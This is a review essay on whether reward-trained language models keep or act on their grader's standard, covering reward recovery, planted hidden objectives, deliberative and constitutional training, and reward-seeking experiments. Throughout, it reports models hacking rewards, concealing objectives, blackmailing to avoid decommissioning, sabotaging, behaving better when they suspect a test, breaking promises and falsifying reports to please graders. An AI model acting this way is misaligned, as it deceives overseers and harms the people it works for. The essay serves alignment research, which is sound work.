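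In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) deal with the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They again compare outputs from before and after training, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. They split the data into five batches and use each batch to narrow the distribution.

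Training on the reward recovered from the first batch led to reward hacking, in which the policy avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off mid-thought. Training on rewards recovered from later batches reduced toxicity about as well as training on the original classifier. Two rewards can therefore agree fairly well on existing text and still lead to very different policies, because training pushes the policy toward text on which the recovered reward is wrong.

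A narrower distribution is not necessarily more accurate. In one comparison, processing the data in batches made Bou and colleagues' method far more certain about the weights, but its accuracy was similar. The certainty also applies only within the family of rewards the method considers, so if the real standard depends on something the features miss, more data will not reveal it. Results were weaker for helpfulness, which is less clear-cut than toxicity. The recovered reward agreed with the trained model's side of a pair 72.5 percent of the time with a 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9 percent with an 8-billion-parameter one.

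### A recovered reward need not be stored or consulted

Every pair of language models has an implicit reward, provided that both give every response some probability. If r is defined as β times the log-ratio of their probabilities, one model is automatically the best policy for r with the other as its reference. This holds for the smaller DeepSeek models, which learned by imitating selected text and never received a score, and it would hold for a model fine-tuned on pirate stories. The formula therefore doesn't show that a trained model has its reward inside it, and the existence of an implicit reward is no evidence about how a model was trained. The evidence has to come from tests like those of Razin and colleagues, which check whether the recovered score predicts an evaluator's judgement of new responses.

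Recovering a reward does not show that the trained model represents it, because the log-ratio depends on both the trained model and the reference model. In the worked example, the trained policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. These fit rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with one reference model, and rewards of 0, 0.49 and 1.08 with a reference model that gives all three responses equal probability. If the developers delete the reference model, nobody can work out which set of rewards is right, although the deployed policy behaves exactly as before.

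Recovering a reward from a policy's probabilities does not show that the policy uses that reward. The policy generates text without running the reference model or calculating a ratio. A table of three fixed probabilities would yield the same implicit reward but, like the two-action policy described earlier, would not evaluate anything. Bou and colleagues present their method as a way to verify what language models "are truly trying to achieve". The method finds a score that separates one model's outputs from another's, and it could find the same score if training had only taught the model to avoid certain words.

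## Models taught their grader's standard in words

In the systems described so far, the evaluation standard reached the policy as scores, comparisons between answers, or selected examples. Developers can also write the standard down and train a language model on the text. The model may then be able to state the standard when asked. An accurate statement is evidence of recoverability, because an outsider can read the standard in the model's answers. But a model that can recite a rule may still break it, or may follow it without consulting the text.

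### Planted beliefs about reward models

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, taught a model a false account of what graders reward. They invented 52 biases and attributed them to reward models. For example, reward models supposedly score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even where it spoils the dish, and poems higher if they refer to themselves. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents that presented these biases as fact. They then trained it to write responses that exploited 47 of them, while the other five appeared only in the documents.

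The model also exploited the held-out biases, which training had never encouraged. If it had learned only 47 separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, it would have had no reason to develop unrelated ones. The documents linked the trained and held-out biases by attributing all 52 to reward models. The carry-over is therefore good evidence that the documents' content affected the model's behavior, though five biases are too few to show how reliably this happens.

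The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective from anyone who asked. It followed a standard that it would not state, so questioning it was a poor way to find out what it was doing. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

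One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used related methods on a model trained in this way and found features that respond to descriptions of reward-model biases. These features were active where the assistant's turn begins, even when the user's request was unrelated to reward models. When the researchers suppressed them during a request for a poem, the self-referential ending tended to disappear while the rest of the poem remained.

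This comes closer to showing that the model uses the standard than the experiments on value neurons did. Setting value neurons to zero damaged the model's ability to do mathematics, whereas suppressing these features removed a particular behaviour that the planted beliefs would explain. The model still may not compare responses by how a reward model would score them. It may instead have learned that the assistant is the kind of character those documents describe, and behave like that character.

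The experiment shows that a language model can represent a grader's supposed preferences and act on them. It gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the beliefs and then rewarded the model for acting on most of them. Developers don't normally give a model documents listing the errors of its own reward model, although internet text does include research on reward models in general.

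### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 for its early reasoning models. The method, described in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), is meant to get a model to recall the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policies in its reasoning and apply it, even when the policies are not in the prompt. Different models have access to the policy text at different stages.

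| Stage | What has the policy text | What the trained model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Writing examples | A model that answers each prompt with the relevant policies in front of it | Nothing yet |
| Filtering examples | A judge model, which scores the examples | Nothing yet |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nothing, because the developers remove the policies from the prompts | Prompts, with example reasoning and answers |
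| Reinforcement learning | A judge model, which sees the answer but not the reasoning | A score |
| Deployment | Nothing | The user's prompt |

The policies are removed from the prompts but remain in the training data, because the example reasoning discusses and quotes them. To reproduce that reasoning from the prompt alone, the model has to learn what the policies contain. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the judge serves as a reward model and affects the model being trained only through its scores. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from the judge at this stage so that training would not directly reward reasoning for looking good.

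The team compared models given only the fine-tuning, only the reinforcement learning, both, or no safety training. Each stage alone gave intermediate results, and the two together worked best overall. Because the scores from reinforcement learning produced some improvement on their own, a model can conform better to the policies without learning them from quoted examples. The team also tried putting the policies in the prompt at deployment instead of training on them. This was less reliable, so a model may apply the policies badly even when they are in its prompt.

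A model trained this way often mentions the right policy in its reasoning, and its answers conform to the policies more often. The model may be using the policy it recalls, since the reasoning comes before the answer. But training rewarded the answer and taught the model to imitate the reasoning, so the two could also have improved independently. A direct test would be to replace the recalled policy with a different one partway through the reasoning, leave the prompt unchanged, and check whether the answer changes to match.

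*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) applies the method to a weaker model taught by a stronger one. The stronger model receives each prompt with the relevant policies and writes out its reasoning and answer. The weaker model is trained on these without seeing the policies. Larger teachers were safer on the training prompts. The study traces unsafe behaviour in the resulting models to the base model, and uses this finding to make answers safer at inference time. If that is right, training on policy-based reasoning adds new tendencies without fully removing the old ones, so a model that has learned the policies can still answer as it would have before.

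*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of the method by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The researchers taught models a short written specification against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training data, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 to 0.4 percent.

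That is a large gain in conformity, but the models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that treating the situation as an evaluation made covert actions rarer, and that not doing so made them more common. A policy that simply applied the specification would behave the same way in both cases. Part of the measured improvement may therefore depend on the model recognising tests, and covert actions could be more common outside them.

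### Correct behaviour with and without reasons

Anthropic's written standard for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution, describes how Claude should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to make a model behave that way. Its main tests place the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, the model is reading a company's emails when it learns that an employee who is about to decommission it is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, took the harmful option 22 percent of the time on average across the three tests.

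The researchers first tried training on similar dilemmas. They generated responses, used a language model to remove any in which the assistant took the harmful option, and trained on the roughly 10,000 that remained. The rate fell only to 15 percent, even though every example showed the desired behaviour. Selecting examples by their scores from the reward model Anthropic used in ordinary training worked even worse. The researchers believe this reward model was poorly calibrated on how an AI should act in such situations.

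They then added instructions to the prompt while generating the responses, and deleted the instructions before training. The most effective set told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave the final decision to humans. The resulting responses more often explained the choice in terms of ethics and values. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

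| Training examples for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with correct behaviour | About 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with correct behaviour and reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same method with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

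Reasons could help because many rules fit the same correct behaviour. An assistant that leaves a rival system alone might be respecting other people's property, following the latest instruction or failing to notice the opportunity. In CoinRun, adding levels with the coin away from the wall separated getting the coin from reaching the wall, two goals that had earned the same reward. An explanation may separate rules within a single example by indicating which feature of the situation made one option better. But the model might instead have picked up a general habit of discussing ethics before it acts, which would also lower the rate of misbehaviour. Training on equally long ethical discussions that gave irrelevant reasons would help distinguish these two possibilities.

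In the advice examples, a user describes a situation in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant advises them. These examples are less like the tests because the assistant faces no threat and has no action to take. Training on them still worked as well as training on about 28 times as much text in which the AI itself faced dilemmas, so the model had not just memorised the response to a familiar scene.

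To make the examples, Claude wrote a user's request, revised it, and answered it under instructions to follow the constitution. Claude then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. The trained model made harmful choices 2 percent of the time when the researchers left out the revision of the request, close to the result of the full procedure, and 19 percent of the time when they left out the final rewrite.

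The constitution was therefore most useful as a reference when writing the examples, although the final step also gave Claude a second attempt at the answer. Comparing that step with a rewrite done without the constitution would show how much the text contributed. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the examples and was then trained on them. It could already give suitable advice when it had the right text in front of it, and training made it more likely to act on the same principles without the text.

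### A better test score and wider improvement

Training a model on dilemmas like those in a test can make the test less informative, as the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* points out. Developers lose a way to detect misbehaviour without having fixed most of it. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment, in which the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas before release, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained without them. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison by Kutasov and colleagues is stronger evidence.

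In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took training conversations in which users made harmful requests and added descriptions of software tools, along with longer and more varied system prompts (the developer's instructions to the model). The tools were of no use in the tasks, but scores on the dilemmas improved somewhat faster during reinforcement learning. Since the harmful requests had not changed, the model's good behaviour must have depended partly on whether the setting resembled a plain chat. This suggests that the model was conforming in familiar settings more than applying a standard wherever it was relevant.

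### Learning the constitution as a fact

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on the constitution more directly, using generated documents that discuss Claude's character and values in the style of the text language models learn from before chat training. Training on a large set of these documents and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. These figures are not comparable to the 22 percent average in the table, because this test covers only blackmail and starts from a different model.

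The documents taught the constitution's content better than chats containing the same information. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while chats mainly teach them how the assistant talks. A chat in which the assistant describes its values might teach the model those values, or only that the assistant makes things up when asked about its values.

A model trained on such documents might learn only to recite the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing models trained on different mixtures and amounts of documents. Models that recalled more facts from the constitution also followed it more closely when answering open-ended questions, and they blackmailed less often. The researchers conclude that the models had partly internalised the content.

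Recitation and conformity tended to improve together, but this correlation doesn't show that the recalled facts produced the better behaviour, because more training text could have improved both separately. Kutasov and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving the open-ended answers.

The models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently store the constitution as information about a character called Claude without fully adopting that character. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. The AI's name doesn't affect whether sabotage is wrong by the constitution's standard, so something other than that standard was affecting the choice.

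Kutasov and colleagues also asked a model to write fiction about an AI that acts in line with the constitution. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none targeted the test scenarios. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut harmful choices by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The researchers think that a model treats an unfamiliar dilemma as the opening of a drama and continues it as its earlier training text suggests an AI would behave, and that better stories change that expectation. If so, a model's behaviour can come to fit the constitution without the model recalling any of the constitution's principles when it chooses.

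The improvements also lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers took four versions of a smaller model, three of which had been trained on the constitutional documents, and trained them all on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The three versions kept their advantage over the fourth. However, these tasks rewarded much the same behaviour that the documents favoured, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that the documents would protect a model whose training tasks rewarded cheating.

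### What the written reasoning can show

The best evidence that a trained model chooses by the standard comes from what it wrote during the blackmail test. Before the additional training, a model that chose blackmail wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail", but argued that its goal was important enough to go ahead anyway. After training on advice, a model listed five options, rejected blackmail as coercive, and accepted its replacement because the company had followed a legitimate process.

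The second passage compares options and gives reasons for preferring one, as a model using a standard would. But it is a selected example, and the written argument may not have settled the choice. The training examples taught the model to explain good decisions, so it could have learned to produce both the decision and the explanation.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models do more of their work without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning. Such a model could evaluate its options by the constitution without mentioning it, or decide on other grounds and then cite the constitution in its written argument. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore putting more effort into monitoring models' internal activations.

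### Poor generalisation in later models

Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is hard to reconcile with the more hopeful parts of *Teaching Claude Why*, which present character and principles as what does generalise. The accounts differ partly because Kutasov and colleagues measured improvements over weaker training methods, mostly on a few scenarios and on models from 2025, while Lindsey describes wider experience with Anthropic's models up to December 2026. A method can generalise better than its alternatives and still not cover many situations. Even in the most successful experiment with constitutional documents, the model blackmailed someone in about one run in five.

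Failures outside the original tests support Lindsey's assessment. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes four later case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. The researchers found these cases by searching widely for harmful behaviour in simulated workplaces, so the cases show that the failures occur but not how common they are.

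Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to computers or took unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity tests. The company attributes them partly to poor operational security. It also identifies two faults in the models: a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, which means arguing towards a conclusion already favoured. The testers had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents do not show how the models behave in ordinary use. But motivated reasoning is a particular problem for methods that teach a standard in words, because a model that can discuss its principles fluently can also argue that they permit what it is about to do.

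### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI has also moved towards teaching broader principles. The October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the aim as models being able to apply human values in unfamiliar situations.

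Publishing a standard does not make a model conform to it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rulebook, and reports that the company is testing new ways to train the values into them. OpenAI's account describes its goals and is not experimental evidence that its models use the five values to make choices.

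In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he still considers the Model Spec mainly a set of rules for action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character. He also objects that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they give little guidance on hard cases. A model trained on such examples could learn the right answers without learning which principle supports them.

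Mowshowitz quotes a rule from the new Spec that bears on the earlier finding about tests: the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task shows signs of being an evaluation. A model could easily learn to repeat this. To find out whether it follows the rule, researchers would have to vary how much a situation resembles a test, as the work on covert actions did, and check whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

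The five values also often conflict, as Mowshowitz points out. A user may ask for a blunt opinion of a business plan the day after a bereavement, when honesty favours a full answer and care favours a gentler or shorter one. Naming the values does not settle how much weight each should have. A judge model that scores answers during training, as in deliberative alignment, has to weigh the values against each other every time, and the policy learns from that weighting. Someone who read only the Spec, or asked the trained model to recite it, would not learn what the weighting was.

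## The dispute over whether a trained network keeps the standard

A model that can state the standard used to score it in training may still act from habits formed by that scoring. Researchers disagree about whether reward training usually leaves anything more than such habits, and part of the disagreement is about what it would mean for a network to have a goal.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the aim

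Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a trained reinforcement-learning agent will mostly pursue things other than reward, although textbooks describe such agents as maximising it. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by making some actions more probable in some situations. Turner counts an agent as optimising reward only if it would reliably choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward.

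Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and moving the arm. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes. But its training has never strengthened thoughts about the button, so Turner sees no reason why the robot would press it. A robot that cared about putting trash away would even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

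One objection is that training selects agents that get high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours agents that approach red objects as much as it favours agents that want reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who mostly care about other things. Similarly, the CoinRun agent learned to move right. These cases show that selection for reward doesn't have to produce a desire for reward, but not that such a desire is rare.

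In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which the agent chooses actions without simulating their consequences. AlphaGo Zero is outside that scope because it looks ahead and compares positions by their estimated value. Its search still steers towards positions the value network rates highly, which may differ from those the reward function would score highly.

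The essay leaves two further questions open. Turner had not analysed training that starts from a language model, and accepted that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is common to all of them. Both conditions apply to today's chatbots and coding agents.

### Whether shared layers pass the reward to the actor

Some readers objected that Turner's account separates the policy from the reward too sharply. Actors and critics often share layers, and the critic's prediction errors change those layers. The actor could therefore get all the information about reward that it needs.

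The objection is right that the network has the information, but a network can have information without acting on it, as the CoinRun agent's shared network showed. Shared layers make it easier for a policy to learn to choose actions by predicted reward, but they don't ensure that it does.

Another objection concerns an agent that understands its own training and considers whether increasing its reward would be good. If a small change in its weights made it more inclined to answer yes, and it then received more reward, training would reinforce that change. A series of such changes could produce an agent that wants reward.

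For that to happen, the agent must sometimes act on thoughts about reward during training and get more reward as a result. A trash-collecting robot may never act on such thoughts, but a language model has been trained on text about reward functions and graders, and its chain of reasoning can easily start with a guess about what the grader will check. Turner illustrates how this could develop with a person who thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" before eating. The pleasure that follows strengthens both the thought about reward and the decision to eat.

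### Internalising an objective or pointing to it

An agent can pursue reward without containing the reward function. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses networks that search through options and score them against an objective they represent internally. It describes two ways this inner objective might come to match the one used in training.

In internalisation, training adjusts the network's inner objective until it is the same as the training objective. In modelling, the network learns about the training objective as it would any other fact about the world. Its inner objective may then refer to that knowledge, so that the network optimises for whatever it has modelled as the training objective.

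Suppose a grader rewards short functions, and two coding agents both learn to write them. One agent scores its drafts by length, while the other scores them by how well they match its estimate of what the grader rewards, which is initially short functions. Their code looks the same until both read that the grader now rewards long functions, and then only the second agent changes its code.

The standard the second agent uses is its belief about what a grader wants, which may be wrong. If nobody is grading, the belief describes nobody, although the agent may keep guessing what a grader would want.

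Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about a third possibility, which they call deceptive alignment. A network might model the training objective accurately but pursue a different one, satisfying the grader only so that training does not change its real objective. Such a network would contain accurate information about the standard but conform to it only as long as doing so served its other objective.

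### Human values and the brain's critic

Neuroscientists have found systems in the human brain that behave much like an actor and a critic. If a light comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine cells gradually start responding to the light and stop responding to the food, which is no longer a surprise. Herd (2023), in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, proposes that human values are largely the output of such a critic, even for abstractions like freedom. Herd suggests that if a critic governed what an AI system pursued, developers could have the system think about human flourishing and then set the critic's rating of that idea to the maximum.

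One commenter replied with the example of heroin, which would excite their reward system but which they don't want. They argue that this aversion is stored in the actor, as a result of everything the critic has rewarded so far. Someone who extracted only the reward circuitry from the commenter's brain would wrongly conclude that the commenter valued heroin.

The example conflates reward with the critic's prediction of it. Heroin produces a large reward when someone takes it, but in a person who has never taken it, the critic may predict very little reward, or predict misery once the person has heard what happens to addicts. Herd makes this second point, attributing the decision to avoid heroin to the critic's low rating of an addict's life. So the example is a good argument against equating a person's values with their reward function, but a weaker one against locating those values in the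 critic.

Herd accepts that the actor controls much of what people do. When someone acts out of habit, the critic may become involved only after the action, or not at all. But Herd argues that when someone deliberates, the critic rates each imagined outcome and so directly helps make the choice.

A policy running without its critic is closer to the person acting out of habit, and adding tree search with a saved critic, as in PPO-MCTS, brings it closer to deliberation. But the brain's critic keeps running, so if a familiar food starts to make someone ill, the critic can register the bad result and weaken the habit. A deployed policy with fixed weights and no critic will repeat the habit indefinitely. Herd's proposal to edit an AI's values through its critic would not change such a policy unless developers resumed training with the edited critic.

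### How an absent critic can explain behaviour

The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguishes two kinds of cause that help describe this situation. A triggering cause sets off a behaviour, and a structuring cause explains why that trigger produces that behaviour rather than another. When a room cools and the heating comes on, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is that an electrician, who may have left years ago, connected the thermostat to the boiler.

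A critic used only in training is a structuring cause, meaning that it helps explain why a later trigger has the effect it does. On the TCV tokamak, a coil current close to zero triggers the controller to raise the voltage because the reward function penalised currents near zero and the critic's scores passed that penalty on to the policy. Neither the reward function nor the critic is on the machine. The near-zero current and the critic's low scores for staying near zero are both correct explanations of the same voltage.

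Dretske adds an account of how learning gives an internal state its meaning. Suppose a state in an animal reliably indicates that food is near, and learning connects that state to reaching because of what it indicates. The state then has the function of indicating food, and what it represents helps explain why the animal reaches.

By this account, the tokamak controller may well represent the coil current, since training linked the current reading to the voltage because the reading indicated the current. The controller would represent the evaluation standard only if one of its internal states tracked how training scored the plasma, and training had linked that state to the voltage because it tracked the score. The critic's role in training is no evidence of this, because training with the critic could have linked current to voltage without producing such a state, so someone would have to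 look for the state in the policy.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Some researchers doubt that there is a separate goal to look for. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) takes up this question while criticising an argument about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to hide other aims. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had set out the argument in a report: many more possible goals would lead a model to scheme than to behave well honestly, so training is fairly likely to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that the same kind of counting predicts that neural networks will memorise their training data and fail on anything new, which they mostly don't.

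They also reject what they call goal realism, the view that a network's goal explains its behaviour and is distinct from its skills, so that the same skills could serve any goal. They defend goal reductionism, which holds that a network learns a collection of habits that different contexts activate, and that people describe these habits as a goal when that is a convenient summary. Belrose later called this section "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still accept some form of counting after the first objection.

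One argument against the slot is that training usually rewards specialized networks. A network that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current task, and it would miss shortcuts available to a specialized one.

A second argument is that even if the network has an inner objective, that objective would not explain much. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes N surgical plans, a classifier estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Even with an enormous N, they expect plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room forever without operating, rather than ingenious schemes for avoiding lawsuits. The results depend on what the language model tends to propose as well as on the score.

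The hospital system consults an explicit evaluator every time, so it uses a standard, but its behaviour still doesn't fit the intended one. The mathematics policy that learned to exploit its frozen critic's length bias went wrong in a similar way. The hospital example is a good reason not to infer a system's behaviour from the label on its evaluator. It is weaker evidence about networks that predict what would happen next, since a classifier trained on old surgical plans makes no such predictions.

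Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Where most small black dots are flies, a frog that snaps at black dots eats just as well as one that snaps at flies. Fodor thought natural selection needed some way to determine which of the two the frog was after. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise inner goal to determine. They say a system that behaves properly in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right things "in every sense that matters in practice".

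The weak point is the phrase "likely to meet", since the CoinRun agents behaved properly in training but went wrong when the coin was in a different place. A reductionist can accept this, because the tendency to move right in new levels is a fact about behaviour. But good behaviour in training is then not enough to establish which tendencies a network has, so the researcher still has to test it in new situations.

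Carlsmith responds to the reductionist picture by arguing that explicitly represented goals explain some human behaviour. A person buys a plane ticket because they want to be in New York, picture being there and see that the ticket would achieve this. If an AI plans this way, describing it as a bundle of habits leaves out part of the explanation. Carlsmith concedes that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis for a model that had goals only in a figurative sense.

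The absence of a critic does little to settle the dispute between these views. Without one, the goal realist loses the most obvious place to look for the standard, a network that outputs how good things are. But a policy could have learned its own evaluation, with or without a critic in training, and the value neurons that researchers found in language models show that a rough estimate of success can arise from ordinary text prediction. Deleting a separate critic doesn't help the reductionist much either, because it leaves the policy unchanged, including any goal the policy contained. Turner's argument doesn't depend on the deletion, since it concerns what reward did to the policy while the critic was still there.

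### Testing whether models follow the grader

Since 2025, language models have supplied more direct evidence. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes two ways to find out what a policy's behaviour depends on. Researchers can examine the network's internal computations, or change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is close to the pointing that Hubinger and colleagues described, and the experiment resembles telling the two coding agents that the grader now rewards something different.

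The researchers trained two copies of a model on about 9,200 invented documents each. For one copy, the documents described an automatic OpenAI grader that favoured list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who preferred ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The documents never described how AI models responded, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both then wrote code, and the researchers measured

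Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − logit R(users want f, grader wants the opposite)

where R is how often the code has feature f, and logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the grader's preference counted for more than the users'.

The opposing preference is needed because a helpful model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. In an earlier version without it, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions.

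To check the method, the team first applied it to three models trained to please a known party, either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. All three models came from the open model gpt-oss-120b, which already leaned towards the grader, so how a model's lean changes with training is more informative than the size of the lean in a single measurement.

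The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from the reinforcement learning that developed its capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew as training went on. The gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed little. If later checkpoints had only learned the documents better, those gaps should have grown too. However, the grader's advantage did not grow uniformly, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

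In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a coding task that it could finish only with that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

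In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint's 87 percent was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so by default it behaved as if the grader cared most about finishing. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

This is the kind of causal test that was missing for the value neurons. The researchers changed the model's belief about the standard, and its choices changed too. But they had made the belief up. The late checkpoint had acquired a tendency to act on whatever it thought the grader wanted, which it could have without containing any of the rules that actually scored it. Models taught about the supposed biases of reward models had shown a similar tendency, but their trainers had rewarded them for it. Here the tendency grew during training meant to improve the model's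 abilities.

Training models to cheat on tests strengthened the tendency. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, another open model.

These results count against Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a weak motive, but they fit the mechanism Turner proposed. In one example, a late o3 checkpoint's reasoning includes "Would grader mark that as a pass?", and the checkpoint then breaks its promise. If such reasoning often came before high scores, training would have strengthened it, as in the pizza example. o3 also began as a language model, the starting point that Turner had not analysed.

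*Physics of RL* suggests why varied training might favour reasoning about the grader. Training strengthens a habit only in the environments where it helps, and thinking about the grader may help in all of them. This argument assumes that what the model learns in one environment carries over to others. A commenter on the essay adds that thinking about reward might lead a model to try better strategies, so the habit could improve quickly even if it is useless at first. But the same commenter thinks it quite plausible that drives specific to one context are easier to learn.

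Some evidence also comes from inside networks. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found different internal representations in Claude Fable 5 for environments that are easy to cheat in and for those that are not. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the model was using that representation.

### What the model wants the reward for

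A model might follow the grader as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. The belief experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities, and the models' written reasoning hasn't settled the question either. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the same stretch of o3's training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. Metagaming became more common during training, even in tasks where the reasoning stayed about the same length. It accompanied both good and bad behaviour, and the researchers often could not tell from the reasoning why the model had misbehaved. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes nested guesses about what the testers want the model to think they want, which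 allow almost any interpretation.

A model's motive affects its later behaviour. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* compares models that care only about their score on the current task with models that also care about future scores. Only the latter have a reason to hide their behaviour to avoid being withdrawn from use, and the essay calls them "essentially schemers".

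### Reflexes in everyday use

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 essay, starts from the observation that a policy that pursued the grader's approval everywhere would be an exasperating assistant. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its usual software. The essay's writer used the model for programming almost every day and never saw it cheat.

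The essay separates reflexes instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex stays the same when the evidence changes. For example, many models have irritating verbal habits, perhaps because an automatic judge once rewarded them, and the habits persist after a user has made clear they are unwelcome. A model pursuing reward adapts, so if it is trying to obtain a hidden answer key and finds one route blocked, it will look for another. The essay argues that nearly all the bad behaviour people meet in ordinary use is reflex.

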